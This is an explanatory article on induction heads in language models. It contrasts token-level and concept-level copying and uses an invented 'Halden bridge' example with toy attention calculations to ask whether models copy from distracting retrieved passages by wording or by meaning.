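# Token-level and concept-level induction heads: do language models copy from distracting passages by wording or by meaning?

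## How a language model copies from the text it is given

Induction heads are components of a language model that copy from earlier text. When a phrase recurs, an induction head attends to whatever followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to write that again. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found and named these heads in very small models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then studied them in models of up to 13 billion parameters in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. These are token induction heads, which copy one exact token. According to *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), models also contain concept induction heads, which carry over a whole word or name.

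People often give a model a question along with a set of documents, some of which resemble the question without answering it. If the model copies a wrong name from one of these documents, its attention heads led it to that part of the text.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer words and names are split into several. Feucht and colleagues give the example of the bird name "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". A space can also change the split. Elhage and colleagues mention that " Ralph" with a space in front is a single token, but "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". The model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary,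 and a higher logit means a higher probability. A three-token name therefore takes three predictions in a row, and a head that promotes only the next token contributes only a fragment of the name.

Most current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of that token alone. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting representation and everything the earlier layers have added. The model alternates between attention layers, which are the only layers that move information between positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. By the middle of the model, the residual stream at the token "wing" can hold much more than the token itself, including information about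 the text before it.

### Attention as matching and copying

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream $x_i$ at position $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. To find out how much the current position $i$ should take from an earlier position $j$, the head computes the dot product of the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. A function called softmax turns the scores of all available positions into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head then adds up the values in proportion to these weights, applies a fourth matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position:

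$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

In this expression, the weights $A_{ij}$ select which earlier place in the text the head attends to. This matching step depends only on the queries and keys. In the copying step, the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head carries forward from that place. The technical literature calls these two parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues describe them as completely separable. They imagine running the model once to record all the attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In a one-layer model with only attention, the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

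Because matching and copying are separate steps, they produce a characteristic mistake. Elhage and colleagues found that if one head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". When the head attends from "in" back to "keep", it can promote both "mind" and "bay", because the copying step does not depend on why the matching step selected "keep".

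Because the weights add up to one, more weight on one position leaves less for the others. A passage can therefore draw attention away from the right answer just by scoring higher.

### The classic induction circuit

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". In the account that Elhage and colleagues worked out for small models, two heads in different layers would produce this continuation.

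The first is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the token just before and copies information about that token into the current position. The residual stream at "Sally" then contains the information that this token is "Sally" and the one before it was "Aunt".

The induction head sits in a later layer. At the end of the prompt, its query represents the current token, "Aunt". Its keys come from the part of the residual stream where the previous-token head wrote, so each key describes the token *before* its position. The key at "Sally" therefore describes "Aunt" and matches the query, so the head attends there. In the copying step, the value at "Sally" represents "Sally" itself, and the head's output raises that token's logit. If "Aunt" had not occurred before, the head would have attended to the first token of the text and changed almost nothing.

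An induction head finds the word "Sally" mainly by the text around it. Olsson and colleagues note that the content of the attended token is nearly irrelevant to where the head attends, though it is extremely important for what the head then outputs. A one-layer model cannot work this way, because the keys must already contain information written by a head in an earlier layer.

Elhage and colleagues tested the account by feeding their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though the sequence had none of the patterns of ordinary language to help them. The weights also supported the account. In these heads, the matrices that govern matching and copying both had mostly positive eigenvalues, which is roughly what one would expect of a matrix that maps a token onto itself.

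An induction circuit needs at least two heads, and real circuits are often larger. A correction to the 2021 paper reports that two of the induction heads in the same small model also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) presents evidence that some induction heads match on long stretches of preceding text and others on short ones. This would help explain why models have so many heads that seem to duplicate one another. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different method in GPT-2, in which an earlier head passes along the *position* of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the position after it.

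### Two definitions of an induction head

The account so far defines an induction head by its mechanism: a head whose keys an earlier head has shifted by one token, and whose output promotes the token it attends to. To apply this definition one has to trace the circuit through the weights. Olsson and colleagues wanted to study larger models, where the MLP layers make such tracing very hard, so they defined induction heads by behaviour instead. The test uses a random sequence of tokens followed by a repeat of the same sequence, and a head qualifies if it does two things:

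- *Prefix matching*: it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token.
- *Copying*: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Both properties come in degrees. Random tokens keep out simpler heads, such as those that attend to any word that might plausibly come next.

People often treat the two definitions as interchangeable, but a head that passes the behavioural test may use something more complicated than the two-head circuit. The test is also limited evidence of how a head behaves on ordinary prose. Exact repetition is the only pattern in a repeated random sequence, so the test cannot show whether a head can also match on meaning, grammar or sound. Olsson and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They argued more broadly that induction heads account for most of what models learn from their context, and they rated the evidence for this as strong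 and causal in small attention-only models but only correlational in large ones.

They also suspected that the heads follow a looser pattern than the one the test measures. In the strict pattern, if A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head promotes B when A appears again. In the "fuzzy" version, the earlier pair only has to resemble the present one. For instance, A and its counterpart might be the same word in English and French, and some heads that passed the literal test also tracked words across translations.

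Later work at Anthropic has analyzed the matching step in a few cases. The method breaks the residual stream into features, which are directions that researchers label by the kind of text that activates them, and measures which pairs of query and key features produce a high attention score. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads responsible for repeating "Sally" matched partly on names in general and partly on a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally" in the matching step only, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

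In a variant of the prompt, after "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", a query feature for "Mary" matched a key feature for "token after 'Mary'", which is the textbook mechanism. Independently, aunt-or-uncle features in the query and key also matched. The exact match and the match by kind both contributed to the same attention. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification, and their method explains the score at one position better than it explains why that position scored higher than the others.

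The matching and copying steps can differ in how literal they are. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends, in a poem, from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The poem has no earlier "gleam" to match, and the features show that the head instead matches the "ee" sound at the end of a line. It then copies the line break just as a literal induction head would. This is one head on one kind of text, but it shows that a head can copy exact tokens without finding them through an exact match. The usual induction score would not reveal the difference, because it counts only literal matches. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field still lacks tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

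### Retrieved passages and distractors

The matching step matters most when the prompt holds several candidate passages. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system selects passages from a document collection based on the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the language model answers. Designers often rank the passages by their similarity to the question, which is an imperfect guide to whether they contain the answer. *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023) cites evidence that irrelevant material among the supporting documents can dramatically lower a model's performance.

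*The Distracting Effect* (2025) reviews earlier research in which distracting passages reduced the quality of answers but random passages did not. In that research, irrelevant passages from strong search systems also did more harm than those from weak systems. The irrelevant passages that a better system returns presumably look more like the question.

A distractor, then, is a passage that resembles the question but does not answer it. The resemblance can take two forms. A *wording-repeating distractor* reuses the question's words or phrasing. A *paraphrased distractor* expresses something close to the question's meaning in different words. Suppose someone asks "Who designed the Halden bridge?" and the prompt contains these invented passages:

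| Passage | Role |
|---|---|
| "Ingrid Solberg drew up the plans for the Halden bridge." | Answer passage |
| "Anton Moe designed the Halden bridge café." | Wording-repeating distractor |
| "The river crossing at Moss was the work of the engineer Karin Vold." | Paraphrased distractor |

In real distractors, similar wording and similar meaning usually occur together, since passages about similar things tend to use similar words. An experiment has to separate the two on purpose.

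### Patching and ablation

Researchers can record where a head attends, which is how they found retrieval heads, the heads that attend to the relevant span of a long text while the model copies its answer. Beyond this, they have two main ways of testing what a head does.

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, save an internal activation from one run and write it over the corresponding activation in the other. Patching from an intact prompt into a corrupted one shows which activations restore a behaviour, and patching the other way shows which ones break it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats this distinction as crucial to using the method correctly.

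Ablating a head means disabling it, for example by replacing its output with its average output over many texts, to measure how much worse the model performs without it. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) ablated the top 1% and 3% of heads by prefix-matching score and concluded that such heads are essential for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt.

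Both methods need care. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and corruption method can change the result. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads to stop the model from repeating "Sally", but on fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention fixed. They hypothesize that later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending.

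Suppose the model says that Anton Moe designed the Halden bridge. A patching experiment might identify the heads that carried his name forward and show whether they carried one token or the whole name. That would describe the copying step but not the matching step, so we still would not know whether a model that copies the wrong name from a passage found the passage by its words or by its meaning.

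## What each route predicts about a misleading passage

If a model finds a name by the words around it, it should fall for different passages than if it finds the name by what those words mean. The Halden bridge example shows how, with its passages reworded. The prompt ends with "The Halden bridge was designed by", so the model has to supply a name, and three passages come earlier in the prompt:

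| Passage | Role | Tokens in the name |
|---|---|---|
| "The river crossing at Halden follows plans drawn up by Ingrid Solberg." | Answer passage | "Ing", "rid", "Sol", "berg" |
| "A café beside the bridge was designed by Anton Moe." | Wording-repeating distractor | "An", "ton", "Moe" |
| "The river crossing at Moss follows plans drawn up by Karin Vold." | Paraphrased distractor | "Kar", "in", "Vold" |

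The answer passage shares the question's meaning but little of its wording. The sentence with the exact string "bridge was designed by" is about a café. The sentence about Moss repeats the answer passage with a different town and name. For simplicity, every word outside the names counts as one token.

Each name comes at the end of its sentence because the model processes text from left to right. The residual stream at "Ing" can hold information about the words before it but not after it. If the passage began "Ingrid Solberg drew up the plans", a head could not find her name by matching "drew up the plans" at the name itself. Some later position would first have to copy information about the name.

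### Where the two kinds of head would attend

In these passages, a token induction head would attend to the first token of a name ("Ing", "An" or "Kar"). Feucht and colleagues found that concept induction heads tend to attend to the last token of a name ("berg", "Moe" or "Vold"), where the residual stream can represent the name as a whole. They note that attention can also spread over a word, because a model may already predict "windowpane" after processing only "window" and "p". A concept head might therefore attend partly to "rid" as well as to "berg".

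The two kinds of head also produce a wrong name differently. A token head that attends to "An" raises only the logit of "An". Once the model has written "An", the text ends in "bridge was designed by An", which matches the café sentence for five tokens and the other two passages for none, so the first token nearly determines the rest of the name. A concept head that attends to "Moe" would copy the whole name from the start.

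*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) adds up the value and output matrices of the strongest concept heads to make a "concept lens", which extracts a word's meaning from a hidden state. The same sum over token heads gives a "token lens", which extracts the word's written form. Both lenses use only the matrices of the copying step, so they can show what the heads carry, but not why a head attended to "Moe" rather than "berg".

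The difference in position also affects how researchers find these heads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes the usual test for retrieval heads, in which a head scores when its strongest attention falls on a token inside the relevant span that matches the token the model writes. A concept head that attends to "Moe" while the model writes "An" would fail this test even if it supplied the whole name.

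### A toy calculation

Which of the three names wins depends on the matching step. The calculation below is an illustration with invented numbers. It gives each passage a score:

$$\text{score} = a \times (\text{aligned tokens}) + b \times (\text{similarity of meaning})$$

The aligned tokens are the longest run of tokens immediately before the name that matches the end of the question. The café sentence has four, "bridge was designed by", and the other two passages have one, "by". Similarity of meaning runs from 0 to 1, and the example uses 0.9 for the answer passage, 0.8 for the sentence about Moss and 0.6 for the café sentence. The constants $a$ and $b$ set how strongly the head responds to wording and to meaning, respectively.

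Softmax gives each passage a weight proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, so the weights depend only on the differences between scores. A passage that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times as much weight, and one that scores three points higher gets about 20 times as much.

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the head matches only on wording. The scores are 1 for the answer passage, 4 for the café and 1 for Moss. Moe beats Solberg by about 20 to 1. Solberg ties with Vold because the only useful difference between their passages is the town, which is not next to the name.

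With $a = 0$ and $b = 10$, the head matches only on meaning, and the scores are 9 for Solberg, 6 for Moe and 8 for Vold. Solberg now outweighs Moe by about 20 to 1 but Vold by only 2.7 to 1. The distractor that repeats the wording has little effect, and the paraphrased one interferes more.

A head can also respond to both wording and meaning. The café sentence has three more aligned tokens than the answer passage and 0.3 less similarity, so it gets more attention whenever $3a > 0.3b$, or $b < 10a$. At $a = 1$ and $b = 10$, Solberg and Moe each get 42% of the attention, and Vold gets 16%. A head can be quite sensitive to meaning and still attend equally to the right passage and one that repeats the wording.

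Solberg's lead over Vold does not depend on $a$, because their aligned tokens are equal. The lead is $0.1b$, so it grows as the head becomes more sensitive to meaning, provided the head ranks the two meanings correctly. If the head scored Moss at 0.9 and Halden at 0.8, a larger $b$ would make the wrong answer more likely.

### Longer matches and partial matches

There is theoretical support for a score that rises with the number of matching tokens. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, studied transformers on Markov chains, which are sequences where the next symbol depends only on the previous $k$ symbols. The model has to infer the probabilities from the sequence in front of it. They proved that a two-layer transformer can do this by giving each earlier position $j$ a weight

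$$w_j \propto \exp\left(\sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r \cdot \mathbb{1}[x_{T-r+1} = x_{j-r}]\right)$$

where $x_T$ is the last symbol so far and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two symbols are identical and 0 otherwise. The head compares the symbol $r$ places before position $j$ with the $r$-th symbol from the end of the text, and each agreement adds $\beta_r$ to the score. To make this possible, the first layer has $k$ heads, each of which fetches the symbol a fixed distance back. This extends the previous-token head of the classic circuit.

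If every $\beta_r$ equals $a$, the exponent is the same as the wording term of the toy score, except that it also counts agreements that are not adjacent. Both give the same totals for the Halden passages.

When the $\beta$ values are very large, only full matches receive any weight, and the head counts what followed them. At smaller values it also uses partial matches. D'Angelo and colleagues compare this to Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, which older statistical language models used to mix predictions from long and short contexts. So when no passage repeats the question, a head that matches literally falls back on weaker matches, such as "by", and these may point to any name.

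In the formula, the weights of positions followed by the same token add up, so at $a = 1$ it would take about twenty passages with a one-token match for Solberg to equal the weight of the single café sentence. Positions with no match also have a weight of 1 each. In a prompt with 1,000 of them, they would together take about 94% of the attention, and the head would retrieve almost nothing. A head that works in long prompts therefore needs a larger $a$, or some other way to suppress unrelated text. At $a = 3$, the café sentence's lead over the answer passage grows from 20 to 1 to about 8,100 to 1, so the toy ratios probably understate how much a literal match could dominate.

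D'Angelo and colleagues ran experiments with an alphabet of five symbols and contexts of two symbols. The trained transformers, including an ordinary two-layer one with MLP layers, developed the predicted attention patterns. In one task, contexts with the same most recent symbol tended to have similar continuations. A model with only two adjustable numbers, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, did as well on this task as fully trained ones, and the trained models gave more weight to agreement on the most recent symbol. By analogy, a match on "by" might count for more than a match on "bridge", although a real model would presumably also learn that "by" is common and uninformative.

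A fixed set of weights may be too simple. In *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025), the earlier symbols that matter change from one sequence to the next, and a three-layer transformer can work out from the context which ones to use. Real heads do appear to give longer matches more weight, as *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) reports for Mistral-7B.

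The Markov-chain results provide no evidence about matching by meaning. The five symbols are interchangeable, so no two are more alike in meaning than any other two.

### Matching by similarity

Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models*, built an artificial induction head that does match by similarity. It slides a window over the earlier text, compares each stretch with the most recent one, and adds the similarity score to the count of whatever token came next. A small network turns each stretch into a vector, and the score is

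$$\exp\left(-\frac{1 - \cos(e_1, e_2)}{0.1}\right)$$

where $\cos(e_1, e_2)$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. Dividing by 0.1 is the same as multiplying by 10, so this is the toy score with $a = 0$ and $b = 10$, provided that cosine similarity stands in for similarity of meaning. The artificial head still copies one exact token.

Similarity matching predicted text better than exact matching on every dataset Kim and colleagues tried. On FineWeb, a collection of web text, next-token accuracy rose from 19.6% to 28.3% with the Llama 2 tokenizer. On the Pile with the GPT-2 tokenizer, it rose only from 37.0% to 38.7%. The benefit came mainly where the longest exact match was under three tokens. Kim and colleagues therefore combined the two methods, using exact matching only when the match was longer than eight or nine tokens, depending on the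 tokenizer. The four-token match in the café sentence would be too short for exact matching to be used. They later published the method as the "generalized induction head" in *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (2025).

This would seem to favour Solberg, but that depends on how similarity is measured. Kim and colleagues trained the network to rate two stretches as similar if they lead to similar next tokens. "Plans drawn up by" and "bridge was designed by" both lead to a person's name, and so does "portrait painted by". A head that matched on this kind of similarity might recognise all three Halden passages as places where a name comes next, but have little basis for picking the right name. "Semantic matching" can thus mean matching on the facts under discussion or only on the kind of word to expect. The toy calculation assumes that a head can tell Halden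 from Moss, which requires matching on the facts.

Transformers can in principle implement either term of the score. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a two-layer transformer with several heads can match a run of tokens without feed-forward (MLP) layers, although longer runs need more heads. With feed-forward layers, it can also match by a general similarity function, provided the function meets certain conditions. This would let a model recognise synonyms but also antonyms, so a passage about the person who had the Halden bridge demolished could match the question quite well.

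Training alone can also produce such matching. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) replaced words with random vectors. The last vector in each sequence correlates with only one earlier vector, and the model has to output a transformed version of the vector after that earlier one. The two matching vectors are never identical, so exact matching cannot solve the task. The transformers still developed the classic two-head circuit, which appeared just as the error dropped sharply. Finding this circuit in a language model therefore does not show that the model matches by exact wording.

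In a simplified version of the model, Gonon and colleagues also found that continued training could make the weights grow and push attention towards a single best match, and they proved a version of this under specific conditions. In the toy calculation, this corresponds to an ever larger $b$. At $b = 100$, Solberg's lead of 0.1 in similarity would become a ratio of about 22,000 to 1 in attention. But their task contains only one true match per sequence, so they did not test what happens when a near match such as the Moss sentence competes with it.

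### When the answer passage repeats the question

The predictions above depend on the answer passage being a paraphrase. Suppose that it instead reads "The Halden bridge was designed by Ingrid Solberg." It now has six aligned tokens and a similarity of 1, while the two distractors stay as they were. The toy calculation gives these shares of attention:

| Head | Answer passage | Solberg | Moe | Vold |
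|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Literal ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) | Paraphrase | 4.5% | 91% | 4.5% |
| Semantic ($a = 0$, $b = 10$) | Paraphrase | 71% | 3.5% | 26% |
| Literal ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) | Repeats the question | 88% | 12% | 0.6% |
| Semantic ($a = 0$, $b = 10$) | Repeats the question | 87% | 1.6% | 12% |

The two heads give opposite results when the answer is paraphrased. When the answer repeats the question's wording, they are almost equally successful and differ only in the small share that goes to the wrong names. An experiment that plants a fact and asks for it in the same words therefore provides little evidence of how the model found it. Even then, the literal head succeeds only if it compares far enough back. If it compared only the last four tokens, it would tie between Solberg and Moe.

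An answer passage can also share many words with the question without repeating them in the same sequence. "The Halden bridge is a structure designed by Ingrid Solberg" contains nearly all of the question's words, but only "designed by" comes directly before the name. The literal toy head would still favour Moe by about 7 to 1. A head that matched shared words in any order would favour Solberg, because "Halden" appears in her passage and not in the café sentence. Studies that measure how many words a passage shares with the question do not distinguish literal matching in sequence from literal matching in any order.

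### Four combinations of matching and copying

It is tempting to assume that token heads match on wording and concept heads match on meaning. The two labels, however, describe only what a head carries forward. Olsson and colleagues already treated prefix matching and copying as separate properties, and each can be literal or not:

| Matching | Copying | Attends most to | Disabling these heads should reduce |
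|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Verbatim | "An" | Wrong answers of "Anton Moe" |
| Literal | Whole-word | "Moe" | Wrong answers of "Anton Moe" |
| Semantic | Verbatim | "Ing" | Right answers, and wrong answers of "Karin Vold" |
| Semantic | Whole-word | "berg" | Right answers, and wrong answers of "Karin Vold" |

The table assumes that the answer passage is a paraphrase. The first row covers the textbook token induction head. The artificial head of Kim and colleagues belongs in the third row because it uses similarity to find where to copy from, then copies the exact next token.

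The usual reading of the dual-route model leaves out the second row, but the way Feucht and colleagues found concept heads gives reason to take it seriously. In their prompts, a string of random tokens came before a name and then appeared again, and the heads had to supply the name after the second string. As in the standard test for induction heads, exact repetition was the only clue to where to copy from. A head could therefore do very well by matching the string literally and copying the whole name. In the Halden prompt, such a head would copy "Anton Moe" as a unit only because "bridge was designed by" came before it.

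Neither step alone identifies a head's contribution. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* describes a case in which the model should answer "Yuki" from a passage about the Eiffel Tower. One head puts 30% of its attention on "Eiffel Tower", but its output adds almost nothing to the answer's logit. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that formed them, also found that a score based only on prefix matching was worse than a score for the whole head at picking out the examples that promote induction. A head that attends to the café sentence may therefore have no part in the wrong answer.

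### What disabling heads should do

Ablation could help distinguish the four combinations, as long as researchers record which name the model gives, not only whether the name is right. Suppose for illustration that the model has one token head and one concept head, and that its answer reflects the average of their attention. If the token head matches literally and the concept head semantically, the intact model would answer "Moe" 47% of the time, "Solberg" 38% and "Vold" 15%.

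If each route has its own way of matching, disabling the token head should leave only the semantic match. Correct answers should then rise to 71% and the wrong answer "Moe" should fall to 3.5%, but the other wrong answer, "Vold", should rise to 26%. Disabling the concept head should send 91% of the answers to "Moe".

If both kinds of head match literally, disabling either kind leaves "Moe" at 91%. The ablation might change how the model writes the name, but not which name it writes. Feucht and colleagues report a similar change in wording, with models paraphrasing text when their token heads are disabled. This shows that the remaining heads can carry meaning, but it is compatible with both literal and semantic matching. If both kinds of head match semantically, disabling either kind leaves "Solberg" at 71% and "Vold" as the main error.

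In the remaining case, the token head matches by meaning and the concept head by wording. The predictions then reverse, so disabling the token head makes "Moe" more likely and disabling the concept head makes it less likely. This result would contradict the assumption that token heads match by wording.

The effect of rewording a passage should depend on which kind of matching causes the error. If literal matching causes it, changing the café sentence to "A café beside the crossing is the work of Anton Moe" should remove most of the error, even though the meaning hardly changes. If semantic matching causes it, changing the Moss sentence to "The Moss bridge was designed by Karin Vold" should make much less difference.

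Invented names complicate the ablation. A concept head may have little to copy if "Karin Vold" never appeared in the training data and the model processes the name as a string of arbitrary tokens. Disabling token heads could then make the model less likely to produce any of the three names, because it can no longer spell them. Familiar names would make a fairer test, but the model might then answer from what it learned in training, so the passages would have to pair those names with facts that were not in the training data.

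A small effect would also be hard to interpret, because other heads can take over. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* observed a related pattern when it altered the training data and changed how induction heads developed. In a model with 14 million parameters, the heads mostly changed in the same direction, but in one with 160 million, some became much weaker while others became stronger. That compensation arose during training, whereas ablation disables heads in a finished model. Still, if disabling the token heads left the rate of "Moe" answers unchanged, the concept heads might match literally too, or the ablation might have missed some token heads.

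## Swapping activations: heads that copy the next token and heads that copy the whole word

Researchers have to find token heads and concept heads before they can disable them. Llama-2-7b, the model that Feucht and colleagues studied most closely, has 1,024 attention heads, and nothing in its architecture shows which ones copy tokens and which copy words. The idea that there might be two routes came from a theory in the psychology of reading, which holds that readers use one route to recognise a familiar word as a whole and another to turn an unfamiliar word into sounds piece by piece.

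To tell the two kinds of head apart, Feucht and colleagues looked one token further ahead than usual. Suppose the model is about to write "cardinals", which consists of the tokens "card" and "inals", for a second time. A head that carries only "card" and a head that carries the whole word would both make "card" more likely, but only the head that carries the whole word should also make "inals" more likely at the following step.

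### The clean and corrupted prompts

Feucht (2026), in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, explains the test with the text "I hear the cardinals! I hear the". The actual prompts had random tokens in place of "I hear the" and a name in place of "cardinals". To get random tokens, Feucht and colleagues shuffled the tokens of real documents, because a vocabulary also contains tokens that a model hardly ever saw in training and may handle oddly. The clean prompt has this form:

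$$x_1 x_2 \dots x_n \; c_1 \dots c_m \;|\; x'_1 x'_2 \dots x'_n \; c'_1$$

Here the $x$'s are random tokens, $c_1 \dots c_m$ are the tokens of the name, and the bar is a line break. A prime marks the second occurrence of a token, so $x'_1$ is the same token as $x_1$. The prompt stops after the first token of the name, and the model has to supply the second.

The corrupted prompt has the same second half, but other random tokens replace everything before the line break:

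$$y_1 y_2 \dots \;|\; x'_1 x'_2 \dots x'_n \; c'_1$$

The test then goes through these steps for each head:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the head's output at $x'_n$, the last token before the name starts again.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and note the probability of $c_2$, the name's second token.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the head's output at $x'_n$ with the saved one.
4. Subtract the first probability from the second.

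In the "cardinals" example, the corrupted prompt contains no earlier "cardinals". The model can still predict "inals" from the "card" just before it, but it can do so equally well with or without the patch, so any increase in the probability of "inals" must come from the head's clean-run activation.

The patch changes what the head writes to the residual stream at $x'_n$, one position before $c'_1$, where the model predicts $c_2$. A head in a later layer then has to carry that information to $c'_1$, so a head in the last layer can never score. Feucht and colleagues found most concept heads in the early to middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. The test itself may cause some of this difference.

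### The two copying scores

The concept copying score of head $h$ in layer $l$ is its average effect over a set of names $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\text{ConceptCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \Big( P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted, patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted}) \Big)$$

For the token copying score, a string of random tokens $r_1 \dots r_m$ takes the place of the name, and the prediction of interest is the very next token, $r_1$:

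$$\text{TokenCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big( P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted, patched}) - P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted}) \Big)$$

The model makes this prediction at $x'_n$, the same position as the patch, so a last-layer head can score here.

With two kinds of text and two positions, there are four possible measurements. Feucht and colleagues calculated all of them but ranked the heads by only two:

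| Text to copy | Next token | Token after next |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Not used, because both kinds of head could promote it | Concept copying score |
| Random tokens | Token copying score | Baseline for copying arbitrary lists |

The names were 1,024 subjects from CounterFact, a dataset of statements such as "Paul Chambers plays bass". Feucht and colleagues scored every head in four open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. The models' training data ranged from about 0.3 trillion tokens for Pythia to more than 15 trillion for Llama-3-8b.

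Few heads were near the top of both rankings. Across all heads, the two scores were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. A head that is good at copying random tokens therefore usually does not help with the later parts of a name. The overlap at the top of the rankings was smaller in the Llama models than in OLMo and Pythia.

### The size of the effects

The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b is head 14.1 (head 1 in layer 14), with a score of 0.0011. This means that patching it raised the probability of the second token by about a tenth of a percentage point on average, for instance from 1% to 1.11%. The next-best head scored roughly ten times lower.

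Such small effects are not surprising for a single head, since the rest of the corrupted run contains no trace of the earlier name. But because they are so small, the score is better for ranking heads than for judging how much each head contributes to an answer. Patching many heads at once, as in the translation experiment below, gives stronger evidence.

The random-token baseline tests another explanation, that concept heads copy any sequence of several tokens. If so, they should raise the probability of the second token as much for a random string as for a name. Some heads did raise it for random strings, but in every model the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for names. Feucht and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that the heads copy meaningful units.

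The threefold difference is probably weaker evidence than it seems, because the score measures differences in probability. Suppose a head multiplies the odds of the second token by 1.1. If "inals" already has a 1% chance after "card", this adds about 0.1 percentage points. If a random token has a 0.01% chance, the same multiplier adds about 0.001 points. A head that copied lists of random tokens as strongly as names would therefore still score lower on the lists.

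A head can also score highly without carrying the complete name. If the prompt ends in "card" and the head has carried over only the idea of a bird, "inals" should still become more likely. For a personal name, a hint of the person's nationality or profession might be enough. The translation experiments test more directly whether these heads carry a particular word.

### Next-token and last-token attention

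To find out where the heads attend, Feucht and colleagues used the same kind of prompt but stopped it at $x'_n$, just before the name would start again. They defined a *last-token matching score*, which is the attention from $x'_n$ to the final token of the earlier name:

$$\text{LastTokenMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} A^{(l,h)}[x'_n, c_m]$$

The *next-token matching score* is the attention from $x'_n$ to $r_1$, the first of the random tokens that followed the earlier occurrence:

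$$\text{NextTokenMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} A^{(l,h)}[x'_n, r_1]$$

This second score is the same as Olsson and colleagues' prefix-matching score. The names in the last-token test had two to five tokens, so the first and last tokens were always different.

To compute the attention $A$ in these formulas, Feucht and colleagues multiplied each softmax weight by the length of the value vector at that position, then rescaled the results to add up to one. A head with nothing to copy often puts most of its attention on the start of the text, where the value vector tends to be short, so the head outputs little. The correction keeps this attention from hiding attention that contributes more to the head's output.

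In Llama-2-7b, the strongest token heads mostly had high next-token scores, and the strongest concept heads mostly had high last-token scores. When the model was about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attended to "window" and the concept heads to "ane".

Across all heads in the model, token copying correlated with next-token attention at 0.63, and concept copying correlated with last-token attention at 0.44. Squared, these correlations mean that attention accounts for about 40% of the variation in token copying and 19% in concept copying. The correlations were significant in all four models, but Feucht and colleagues describe the data as quite noisy. A head that attends to the end of a name is more likely to copy it, but many heads do one without much of the other, so selecting concept heads by attention alone would give a rather different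 list from selecting them by concept copying.

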